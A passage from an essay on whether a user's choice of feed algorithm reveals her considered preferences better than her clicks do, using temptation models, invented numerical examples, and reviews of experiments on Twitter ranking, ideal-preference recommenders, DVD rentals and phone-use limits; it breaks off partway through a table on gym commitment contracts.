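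Each item *x* has a commitment value *u*(*x*), which is what it would be worth to her if it were the only option, and a temptation value *v*(*x*), which measures how strongly she craves it at the time. (This *v* is unrelated to the one in the previous model.) The value of a menu *A* is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

The first part gives the item she will pick, which is the best compromise between the two values. The second part subtracts the temptation value of the most tempting item on the menu, whether or not she picks it.

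Suppose that for Dana, a documentary has *u* = 5 and *v* = 1, and a clickbait clip has *u* = 2 and *v* = 3.

| Menu | What she watches | *u* + *v* of her pick | Highest *v* on the menu | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary only | Documentary | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Documentary and clip | Documentary | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Clip only | Clip | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Resisting the clip lowers her utility by 2, but her viewing history doesn't show this because she watches the documentary whether or not the clip is there. The only sign of it is that she prefers the menu without the clip. A person who feels no temptation never gains from losing an option, because she can ignore it.

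If the clip's temptation value rises from 3 to 5, Dana gives in. The clip now scores 7 against the documentary's 6, and the menu with both is worth 7 − 5 = 2, the same as the clip alone. An observer who saw her pick the clip might conclude that she preferred it, although she would have been much happier if the menu hadn't included it.

This is probably the best formal argument for taking algorithm choice seriously. It also avoids treating Dana as two people. In an older approach, dating to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, the morning self and the lunchtime self have different preferences, and removing an option is a clear improvement only if both selves gain. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day, and removing the hamburger clearly makes her better off.

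### How a feed differs from a menu

We can infer temptation from a choice between two menus only when one is a subset of the other. If Dana switches from popular videos to a documentary feed, she gets a different set of items, and she may just like documentaries better. Muting an account or filtering out a topic is closer to what Gul and Pesendorfer describe, because it only removes options. Most ranking algorithms move posts further down instead of removing them, so a bored user can still reach them.

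A Bluesky user can also return to her old feed with a tap, whereas a diner in a vegetarian restaurant would have to walk out to get a hamburger. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes an experimental YouTube app that lets people toggle between a version that opens with recommendations and one that opens with a search box. The app's designers wanted to know whether such easy switching would undermine people's self-control. When leaving is this easy, choosing the calmer version is weaker evidence that someone wants to be held to it. Actual demand for restrictions is also noisy in experiments.

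Gul and Pesendorfer's diner knows what is on each menu and how much it will tempt her, but Dana can't know what next month's posts will be. This uncertainty gives people a reason to keep their options open, so she might keep the popular feed for the occasional important story even though the rest of it tempts her. Keeping it is therefore weak evidence that she is content with it.

Another difference concerns how temptation adds up. In the formula, only the most tempting item matters, so a menu with one irresistible clip is as bad as a menu with a hundred equally irresistible ones. This follows from an axiom called set betweenness, which requires that if a person likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, they like the two combined no more than *A* and no less than *B*. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the axiom rules out temptation that builds up as options multiply, and temptation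 that strikes at random. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that it excludes plausible forms of temptation, some of which may be important in applications. This seems to matter for feeds, since people who complain about them usually complain about the hundredth clip rather than the first.

The menu comparison also suits some platforms better than others. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models a user who picks one item from a set of recommendations or does something else with her time. Anwar and colleagues think this describes YouTube and Netflix better than X or Bluesky, where people take in a post almost as soon as it appears. If they are right, a Bluesky user who picks a calmer feed has more or less decided what she will read, while a YouTube user who does the same still has to resist tempting videos among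 her recommendations.

In Anwar and colleagues' model, a person scores each item by a weighted average of its enrichment, meaning its real value to her, and its temptation. If a documentary has an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 1, and a clip has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 3, she picks the documentary only when she gives enrichment more than 40% of the weight. The model assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose what to watch, because rating involves more deliberation. Supporters of algorithm choice need a similar assumption about choosing a feed. That assumption is reasonable, but using it in a model doesn't test it.

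A feed chosen for its enrichment can fail even if the choice is sincere, because the user may not watch what it recommends. Anwar and two colleagues describe how one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. A platform that had responded to the order by recommending more four-hour epics would have lost its customer to something else, possibly something worse. They conclude that a good recommender has to consider both how enriching an item is and whether the person will watch it. A user's choice of feed shows only what she thinks of the items before she is faced with watching them.

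### Weighing bias against noise

The *Lawrence of Arabia* order suggests that people's choices of feed are also biased. Whether a choice is still a better guide than clicks depends on how their biases compare and how noisy a single choice is.

Suppose a designer wants to estimate how strongly Dana would, on reflection, prefer documentaries to clips. The numbers here are invented. Her clicks understate the preference by 0.5 on some scale, and each click has a noise variance of 1. Averaging 1,000 clicks gives an expected squared error of 0.5² + 1/1,000 = 0.251, nearly all of it from bias. Her single choice of feed understates the preference by only 0.2 and has a noise variance of 0.16, so its expected squared error is lower, at 0.2² + 0.16 = 0.20.

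The choice is only slightly more accurate than the clicks, though. If Dana misunderstood what the feed does and the bias is really 0.4, the choice's error rises to 0.32 and the clicks become more accurate. The two are equally accurate at a bias of about 0.3. The example also assumes that one choice is much less noisy than one click. If they were equally noisy, the choice's error would be 1.04.

The designer doesn't have to pick one signal. If she gives the choice a weight of *w* and the clicks the rest, and the noise in the two is independent, the expected squared error of the average is

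$$\big[\,0.2w + 0.5(1-w)\,\big]^2 + 0.16\,w^2 + 0.001\,(1-w)^2$$

This is smallest when *w* is about 0.6.

| Evidence used | Squared bias | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clicks | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.251 |
| One choice, bias 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.20 |
| One choice, bias 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.32 |
| Both, weight 0.6 on a choice with bias 0.2 | 0.102 | 0.058 | 0.16 |
| Both, weight 0.6 on a choice with bias 0.4 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.25 |
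| Both, weight 0.54 on a choice with bias 0.2 in the other direction | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.06 |

Combining the signals reduces the error to 0.16, which is lower than with either alone. If the designer uses the same weight without realising that Dana misunderstood the feed, the result is no better than using only the clicks.

So far both signals have understated Dana's preference for documentaries. But clicks plausibly overweight what tempts people, while choices of feed may overweight what people think they ought to watch. In the last row, the choice overstates her preference by 0.2, so the two biases partly cancel and the error drops to 0.06. Replacing clicks with choices would then be a mistake, even though the choice is the better signal on its own.

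This relies on the noise in the two signals being independent, which may not be true on real platforms. If a flashy thumbnail led Dana both to choose a feed and to click on its posts, the two signals would share some of their error, and averaging would remove less of it. The biases are the hardest to determine. Experiments can measure gaps between what people click and what they later judge worthwhile, but those judgements may also be biased.

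### How much a single choice can say

Even a sincere and well-informed choice of algorithm carries little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among four algorithms carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits on average, and only if all four are equally popular. If 85% of people keep the default and 5% pick each of the others, the average falls to about 0.85 bits.

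Specifying one of the six possible orders of Dana's three posts takes up to 2.6 bits. Her pick among four algorithms carries at most 2 bits, so it couldn't determine the order of even three posts on its own. Ordering ten posts would take almost 22 bits. If she likes one post in every hundred, her reactions to 1,000 posts carry up to about 80 bits, though many of those bits reflect her impulses rather than her considered preferences.

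Some forms of algorithm choice can convey more information. Two sliders with 101 positions each could convey up to 13 bits, and a paragraph describing the ideal feed could convey far more. A user who nudges one slider once uses very little of this capacity.

The few bits in a user's choice of algorithm can still matter a great deal if the system uses them to decide what the feed should aim for. The chosen algorithm usually still learns from behaviour, so it doesn't need the user's choice to rank each post. In the scoring formula for engagement-ranked feeds, the probabilities are estimated from clicks, but somebody has to set the weights. When Dana lowers MySky's "Engaging" slider, she changes how much the predictions count, while her past likes continue to shape the predictions themselves. The weighted average in the table is therefore only a rough picture of how a real system would combine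 her choice with her clicks, since the choice mostly affects the feed's aim and the clicks mostly help predict which posts will achieve it.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much value a user can lose when a company maximises engagement, which suggests when this division of labour should work. Suppose every item in a feed is worth between 2.9 and 3.1 to her, *W* is 1, and the best possible session has about 10 items, for a total value of around 20. If no item has more than a 10% chance of hooking her, she loses at most about 2.3 by letting engagement decide the ranking. If the chance can be as high as 80%, that limit rises to about 14.

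So a user who chooses a feed with little moreish content can let her clicks determine what it shows her with fairly little risk. But if she chooses a feed on a worthy topic whose maker ranks it by watch time, any videos that are very hard to stop watching will tend to rise to the top. Her clicks are a good guide in the first feed but a poor one in the second, and she would have to tell the two apart from a name and a short description.

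## Experiments comparing clicks with what people say they value

The biases in the examples so far were invented. Between 2023 and 2025, four research teams published experiments that give some idea of the real ones. Some compared what people engage with to what they say they want, and one looked at why people click. Engagement is biased, though less uniformly than the example of Dana's outrage clips suggests. People's answers also have problems.

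### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded, but hid from view, the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for them. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in one shuffled list, reporting, among other things, how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

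The chronological tweets are a useful baseline because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either list. If the engagement-ranked list is angrier, her choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. The last column converts each difference into a rough estimate of how often a random tweet from the engagement ranking would score higher than one from the chronological ranking, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. A value of 50% means no difference.

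| What participants reported | Engagement ranking minus chronological | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wants to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 | 45% |
| Author is angry (all tweets) | +0.47 | 63% |
| Author is angry (political tweets) | +0.75 | 70% |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 | 57% |
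| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 | 53% |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one, so by that measure they prefer it. When asked, though, they barely prefer it overall, and they like its political tweets less.

Many platforms offer a choice between just these two rankings. An average user who picked according to her own ratings would have almost no reason to prefer either one. Someone who used Twitter mainly for politics would have a modest reason to pick the chronological list.

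The participants were younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats. Milli and colleagues also captured each person's lists only once. The ranking algorithm has changed since 2023, when it predicted only ten kinds of engagement, but the Stanford-led study of X found a similar problem in 2026.

### Re-ranking the tweets by people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third ranking. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if she wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to see them, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement ranking, this ranking contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political camps.

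Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, while tweets written by the other side became rarer. Suppose a left-wing user's feed contains two tweets that attack the left and two that attack the right. If she rejects only the two that attack the left, the number of hostile tweets halves, but all the remaining ones attack the right.

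Milli and colleagues also found no significant difference between the re-ranked list and the engagement ranking in how readers felt about either side. So a feed ranked by people's answers may suit them better without improving public debate much, and it may show them less of what their opponents think.

This was a limited test of ranking by stated preference. Only three scores were possible, so many tweets tied. If a participant wanted to see 14 of her 20 tweets, the ten she got were picked at random from those 14. Engagement had also selected about half of the pool, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell a lot and readers did not see more from their own side, so the loss of opposing views is avoidable. But the new tie-break reflects the researchers' view of good debate, much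 as MySky's "Constructive" score reflects its designers' view.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, distinguish "wants", which are most rewarding right away, from "shoulds", which are more rewarding in the long run. They note that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A recommender that learns from what people stream will learn their wants.

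Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender based on something like what people think they should read. First, 898 people rated 52 social media posts about news articles. For each post, they rated how likely they were to read the article now or save it for later, how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read it, and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to.

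The researchers used these ratings to train two recommenders. Both take a person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of 42 articles as input. One predicts how much she actually wants to read each of the other ten articles, and the other predicts how much she ideally wants to.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Depending on their group, they got the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. Both recommenders beat the random picks on every measure. The table compares the two recommenders, using the 2,504 people for whom they would have picked different articles. The last column converts the published test statistics into approximate standard deviations, assuming the two groups were the same size.

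| Measure (1–7 scale unless stated) | Actual | Ideal | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% | – |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 | +0.25 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
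| Felt the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

People who got an article matched to their ideal preferences enjoyed it less but felt better off for having read it. This is the best experimental evidence here that basing recommendations on people's ideals can do them some good by their own account.

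The experiment is weaker evidence about clicks, because both recommenders learned from what people said. Participants reported their "actual" preferences on a slider, just as they reported their ideals. Dana's clicks at ten at night may be further from her ideals than her calm estimate of what she wants to read. If so, a recommender trained on clicks would have done worse than the one trained on reported "actual" preferences.

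Other features of the design favoured the ideal recommender. The researchers chose the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely. One offered tips on personal finance, for example, and another revealed a paternity scandal. Most feeds probably contain fewer such stark contrasts. In the training data, the ideal recommender's picks also scored about 15 points higher than the other recommender's on the 100-point ideal scale, but only about 4 points lower on the actual scale.

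The more serious problem is that all participants had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. They chose between it and a random article from the same ten, and 60% of the ideal group preferred the random one. The gains in the table were similar whether or not people had chosen the recommendation, so reading it seems to have benefited even those who preferred the other article. But a platform can't make anyone read, and many users would leave a good recommendation unopened, as happened with the *Lawrence of Arabia* DVD.

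### Rushed choices and slow ones

If clicks are misleading because people make them without thinking, slower behaviour should be a better guide. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Automating Automaticity* for in-group bias, a tendency to favour people of one's own race, gender or religion. They predicted that algorithms trained on automatic behaviour would show more of this bias than algorithms trained on deliberate behaviour.

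In the lab, participants picked four films from a list in which each film had a review. The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers names that suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of people.

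| | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (981 people): extra chance of choosing an in-group reviewer's film | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Experiment 1: algorithm's boost for in-group films | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2 (753 white men): extra chance of choosing an in-group reviewer's film | 0.8 points (not significant) | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Experiment 2: algorithm's boost for in-group films | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

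In both experiments, the algorithm trained on rushed choices was more biased, even though the second experiment found no clear bias in the choices themselves. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages many similar choices, which brings out small tendencies that are hard to see in any one person. Ranking then magnifies these tendencies. If the only difference an algorithm detects between two groups of films is half a point in predicted popularity, it ranks every film in one group above every film in the other.

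That mechanism is real, but it doesn't fully explain the second experiment. The rushed men favoured their own group slightly less than the unhurried men did, yet the algorithm trained on the rushed men's choices was more biased than the one trained on the unhurried men's. It may have learned some chance patterns.

The human result in the first experiment is also uncertain. Rushing raised the bias by 1.7 points. Agan (2025) registered a plan, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, for a larger version of the experiment with 1,600 white men. By the registration's estimate, that design could reliably detect an effect of rushing only if it were at least 2.1 points. The original experiment had far fewer people, so it was too small to establish a difference of 1.7. A week later, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where economists file such plans, added another 1,600 people to the plan, with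 a rushed condition of only one minute. The researchers said they did not know how fast people have to go before they feel stressed or act automatically. Neither entry includes results.

Agan and colleagues also studied Facebook. Over video calls, 662 American users went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated how much they wanted to see each post made by a person. Among posts that users rated equally, the feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no such bias in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. In a separate survey, users said they put more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts.

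For some of the American users, the researchers could compare answers with engagement directly. People of the user's own race wrote 45% of the ten posts the user most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 60% of the ten posts the user had most recently liked or commented on.

Adding a friend is quite similar to choosing an algorithm, since people do it rarely and with some thought, and it affects what they see for a long time. The Facebook results therefore give some reason to expect less unwanted prejudice in algorithm choices than in clicks. It isn't a strong reason, because the two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people behave when using them.

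More thought doesn't always reduce bias towards one's own group. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to the other political side. They suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate, unlike the racial and religious biases that Agan and colleagues studied.

### Clicking to teach the algorithm

People sometimes choose what to click based on how they expect the algorithm to respond. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Spotify user who skips a "guilty pleasure" she likes because she fears getting too many songs like it. If many people do this, clicks reflect some of the considered preferences that supporters of algorithm choice hope to capture by letting people choose an algorithm.

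Cen and colleagues built a music player that played random songs to everyone, and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told about half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new.

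Participants who were told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song than those who didn't. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm what they liked.

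The researchers considered whether participants were just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They noted that people who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people who were told nothing, although nobody had mentioned the buttons. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on other parts of the player, which no instructions mentioned.

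This defence works better for the promise of recommendations than for the descriptions of the algorithm. If people respond to a description to get better recommendations, the description should affect those who expect recommendations more than those who don't. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that people assume from experience that likes matter most. But participants who expected no recommendations may also have been trying to supply the kind of data the researchers seemed to care about.

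In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they steer algorithms on real platforms. Some browse in private mode, and some keep separate accounts for different moods, which is an informal way of choosing an algorithm.

Steering weakens the premise that clicks do not identify second-order preferences. In the earlier example, what people watched revealed nothing about who regretted the outrage clips. Now suppose that contented users like 20% of the clips they watch, while those who regret the clips like only 10%, to avoid being sent more. If Dana watches 30 clips and likes 3, the evidence that she regrets them has a strength of

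$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.2}\right)^{3} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{27} \approx 3$$

If 20% of all users regret the clips, the chance that Dana regrets them rises to about 43%. These numbers are invented. The platform would also need to know how often Dana likes other posts, because a user who rarely likes anything would look the same as one who regrets the clips.

A strategic click also depends on the user's beliefs about the algorithm, which may be wrong. Some strategic clicks are meant to change other people's feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, a 2025 paper on how people shape their recommendations, cites research on TikTok users who engage with posts partly to counter the suppression of marginalised groups there. The survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) also includes questions about this practice. A like given for this reason expresses a considered preference, but the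 platform would be wrong to conclude that the user wants more such posts in her own feed.

Even the Spotify user may not have a second-order preference in Frankfurt's sense, since she might be happy with her taste in songs and just want variety. Cen and colleagues distinguish steering from the conflict between a reflective and an impulsive self. So users put some forethought into their clicks, but a platform can't easily separate it from impulse.

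### How far to trust people's answers

The gap between clicks and answers shows bias in clicks only if the answers are closer to what people value. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is an obvious reason to doubt that they are.

Social desirability bias is most worrying in the Facebook audit. Users said they wanted to see posts by people of other races about as much as posts by people of their own, which is also what someone would say to avoid looking prejudiced. They gave these ratings to an interviewer who could see their screen. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They add that hiding a bias would mean keeping a running tally over 60 posts. But a user could hide it without a tally by rating each post from someone of another race a little more generously.

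They also reply that social desirability should have affected the friend suggestions just as much, and they found no bias there. But users rated how much they wanted to see each post, whereas for suggested friends they rated how *familiar* the person was, and people have less reason to distort their answers about whom they recognise.

The other studies offer some reassurance that people don't answer only to look good. Milli and colleagues' participants did not object to attacks on their political opponents, though people trying to appear fair-minded might have. Khambatta and colleagues' participants admitted to enjoying the ideal-preference articles less. Still, phrases like "better off" and "time well spent" encourage respectable answers, and someone who has just read about personal finance may feel she ought to have benefited. The amounts participants said they would pay were also hypothetical.

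Honest answers can also be incomplete. Morewedge and colleagues note that people often know which of two things they prefer without knowing why, and therefore advise against replacing behaviour entirely with stated preferences. This limitation matters less when someone rates a particular tweet than when she has to describe her ideal feed in words.

### A choice nobody had to make

Unlike someone answering a survey, a person choosing an algorithm has to live with the result. That gives her a reason to be honest, but she may also be swayed by temptation. No participant in these experiments faced such a choice. Milli and colleagues' participants never saw the re-ranked tweets as a feed, and Khambatta and colleagues assigned people to a recommender at random. So even if ranking by engagement serves people's stated values badly, it does not follow that people would choose an algorithm that serves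 those values better.

The closest evidence on which recommender people would choose comes from Khambatta and colleagues, who asked participants about using the service again. The results aren't very encouraging. The ideal recommender raised people's sense of being better off by 0.37 standard deviations but their willingness to return by only 0.09, and both groups rated their chance of returning below the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Each person had also tried only one recommender, on one article, so no one could say which of the two they would rather use every day.

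## Experiments on choices and limits that people set in advance

Someone who chooses a ranking algorithm decides now how to rank posts that will arrive later. Psychologists and economists have long studied other decisions made in advance, such as which film to watch next week or how long to spend on Instagram tomorrow. People in these studies made real choices and then lived with them, so the results give some idea of whether planning ahead brings people closer to what they want on reflection.

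### Serious films for later

Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), in *Mixing virtue and vice*, compared two ways of choosing a series of films: picking them all at once, or picking each one when its turn came. The list had 24 films, some "low brow", like *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and some "high brow", like *Schindler's List*, as Bushong (2022) recounts in *Applications of Present Bias*, a set of economics lecture slides. For the same evening, 66% of people picked a lowbrow film. Only 37% did so for a film they would watch a week later, and 29% for one two weeks later. (The Washington Times (2010) describes gaps of two days instead, so the exact delays are uncertain.)

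Read and colleagues had predicted this shift. A demanding film takes effort immediately and its benefits come later, and people tend to give extra weight to immediate effects, a tendency economists call present bias. In a second experiment, people who chose lottery tickets all at once also picked more tickets for a later prize draw and fewer instant-win tickets.

But people who chose everything at once also picked a greater mix of films and tickets. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, had already found that people choose more variety when they pick several things together for later than when they pick each one just before consuming it. This suggests that advance choices have their own bias. When Dana sets up a feed, she might tick opera, chess and astronomy as well as cooking because a list with only cooking on it looks dull. If she would rather have cooking every evening,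 her clicks will be a better guide to what she wants than the topics she ticked.

Both choices can also be right. Bushong asks whether people's uncertainty about what they will feel like watching could explain the film results. Suppose Dana is tired on two evenings out of three, and then slightly prefers a light film, by 1 point on some scale. On the third evening she is alert and prefers a serious film by 3 points. If she has to choose a week ahead, the serious film is better on average:

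$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 - \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = +\tfrac{1}{3}$$

So Dana always picks a serious film when she chooses in advance, but picks a light one on two nights out of three when she chooses on the night. These invented numbers roughly reproduce the experiment's results without assuming any lapse of self-control. In this case, a service that held her to her advance choice would serve her worse than one that let her choose each evening.

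### DVDs that sit unwatched

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied people who chose among the same films both for later and for now. They used four months of 2006 records from Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company, covering 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers. For a flat monthly fee, a customer could keep three discs at home for as long as she liked. She ranked the films she wanted in a queue, and Quickflix posted the next one whenever she returned a disc. She chose for later when she arranged the queue, and for now when she decided which disc to watch that evening.

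To measure how serious each film was, Milkman and colleagues had 145 American volunteers rate films as things people "should" watch and as things they "want" to watch, then subtracted the second rating from the first. They used the scores of 500 films to predict scores for the rest of the catalogue from features such as genre and age rating. The predictions were fairly crude, since these features explained only 44% of the variation in the volunteers' average scores.

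Customers kept serious films longer. The researchers estimated that the same person would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 war documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. Customers also changed their minds about the order. In 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, they returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was more serious, and 11.3% of the time when it was lighter.

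The two-percentage-point difference is much smaller than the shift in the film experiment. It probably understates the effect, because some customers had already watched the first film when the second arrived and could not reverse the order. Even so, people mostly watched films in roughly the order they had planned. If Quickflix had learned from viewing order instead of the queues, it would have reached similar conclusions about most customers. The gap between what people plan and what they watch may well be larger on a feed, where the next clip takes no effort to start and people have far more than three to choose from.

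### Which choice was the mistake

Read and colleagues end by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want. The DVD records offer some evidence. A customer might sensibly keep a documentary at home for the rare evening when she is in the mood for it, and in that case neither choice is a mistake. Milkman and colleagues argue that experience should not change this habit if it serves her well. But the tendency to keep serious films longer did weaken with experience, and was about 38% weaker among customers whose rental count was one standard deviation above average.

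As these customers gained experience, they learned to watch documentaries sooner. They also rented slightly more serious films, though the increase was not statistically significant. This is a good reason to side with the advance choice in this case, because customers should have learned to stop ordering documentaries if the queue had been the mistake.

This isn't conclusive, though, because a customer might also learn from experience how rarely she needs a documentary in reserve. Experienced customers less often reversed the order of their films to favor a lighter one, but that change was not significant either.

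Milkman and colleagues also surveyed 121 people who had rented a "should" film before a "want" film but returned the "want" film first. Almost two-thirds said the lighter film was more appealing when it came time to watch. Another 31% said they were saving the serious one for the right mood. The first answer fits present bias, but it also fits Dana's tired evenings, when a light film is the better choice.

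### Limits on phone use

A film queue only sets the order of viewing. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people would restrict their own phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% of participants could also set a daily time limit for each of these apps, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, the restricted app closed. Depending on their group, people could get more time immediately, after a wait of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

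Nobody had to set a limit and nobody earned anything by doing so. Even so, 78% of the people offered limits set ones that restricted their use and kept using them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with access to limits used the six apps 22 minutes a day less than the group without, a fall of 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, say that 89% set limits, perhaps because they also count people who later dropped them.)

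Separately, the researchers randomly chose some participants to receive a temporary bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. Three to six weeks after it ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others, apparently because cutting down had weakened the habit.

To work out how much use people would have avoided with perfect self-control, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which a person values an amount of use, *x*, differently before and during it:

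$$\text{in advance: } u(x) \qquad\qquad \text{at the time: } u(x) + \gamma x$$

Here γ is the strength of the temptation. The experiment suggests that removing it would save at least 22 minutes a day, the effect of the limits. But less use today also means a weaker habit tomorrow, which reduces use again. The total works out roughly as if each minute saved led to another 0.54 of a minute saved later, and each of those to a further 0.54, and so on:

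$$22 \times (1 + 0.54 + 0.54^2 + \dots) = \frac{22}{1 - 0.54} \approx 48$$

Allcott and colleagues' own estimate is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. It depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to incentives, and most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger effect. The estimate also varies between people. In the policy brief, it is below 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

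In the model, the advance view, *u*(*x*), counts as the person's real interest, and the extra pull at the time counts as the problem. This assumes that the plan is right, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model does with the reflective self. The evidence that people were better off with limits is weaker than the evidence that they wanted them. Those who had limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones, but their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

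The limits also applied to time, not content. Someone who limits herself to 30 minutes of Instagram may be happy with how it ranks posts. Her limit is evidence that she wants to spend less time on the feed, but it doesn't show whether she wants a different ranking.

### Who asks for a restriction

In Allcott and colleagues' model, a person may underestimate how strongly she will be tempted (γ). If she expects no temptation at all, she sees no point in a limit, however strong the temptation turns out to be. Similarly, people who badly need a calmer feed may never think to choose one.

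Participants in the phone experiment who had no limits or bonuses predicted their future use fairly well, underestimating it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. But the researchers had just told them how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks, and most people know their own phone habits reasonably well. People seem to predict their own behavior less accurately in less familiar settings. Bushong describes an experiment by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin in which people chose how many dull tasks to do for pay. They chose about 6 fewer when the work was immediate than when it was in the future, but their predictions of how many they would choose mostly matched the higher number. A new feed is probably closer to this case, because the user has no record of how she behaves on it.

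People also need to notice that a restriction is available. The surveys in the phone experiment guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature alone would have had less effect. Most large platforms and phones already have tools to limit use, but according to the policy brief, people rarely use them, partly because companies hide them in settings menus. A prompt can help people notice these tools, but it can also create demand that wasn't there before.

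### People who accept opposite contracts

Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, checked for this with gym contracts. Suppose a gym member can choose between $80 outright and $80 only if she goes at least 12 times in the next month. The second offer never pays more, so the obvious reason to accept it is to push herself to go. She is then offered a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if she goes *fewer* than 12 times. Someone who wants a push to exercise more has no reason to accept this contract. If she accepts both contracts, at least one of her choices reflects something else, such as confusion, carelessness or a wish to please the researchers.

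Some people in the experiment accepted both. A hypothetical group of 100 gym members shows how much this can matter. In this group, 30 agree to whatever a researcher offers, 25 really want a push to go more often, and 45 refuse everything.

| Offer | Accept out of confusion or politeness | Accept for the push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid only for going often | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Paid only for going rarely | 30 | 0 | 30 |

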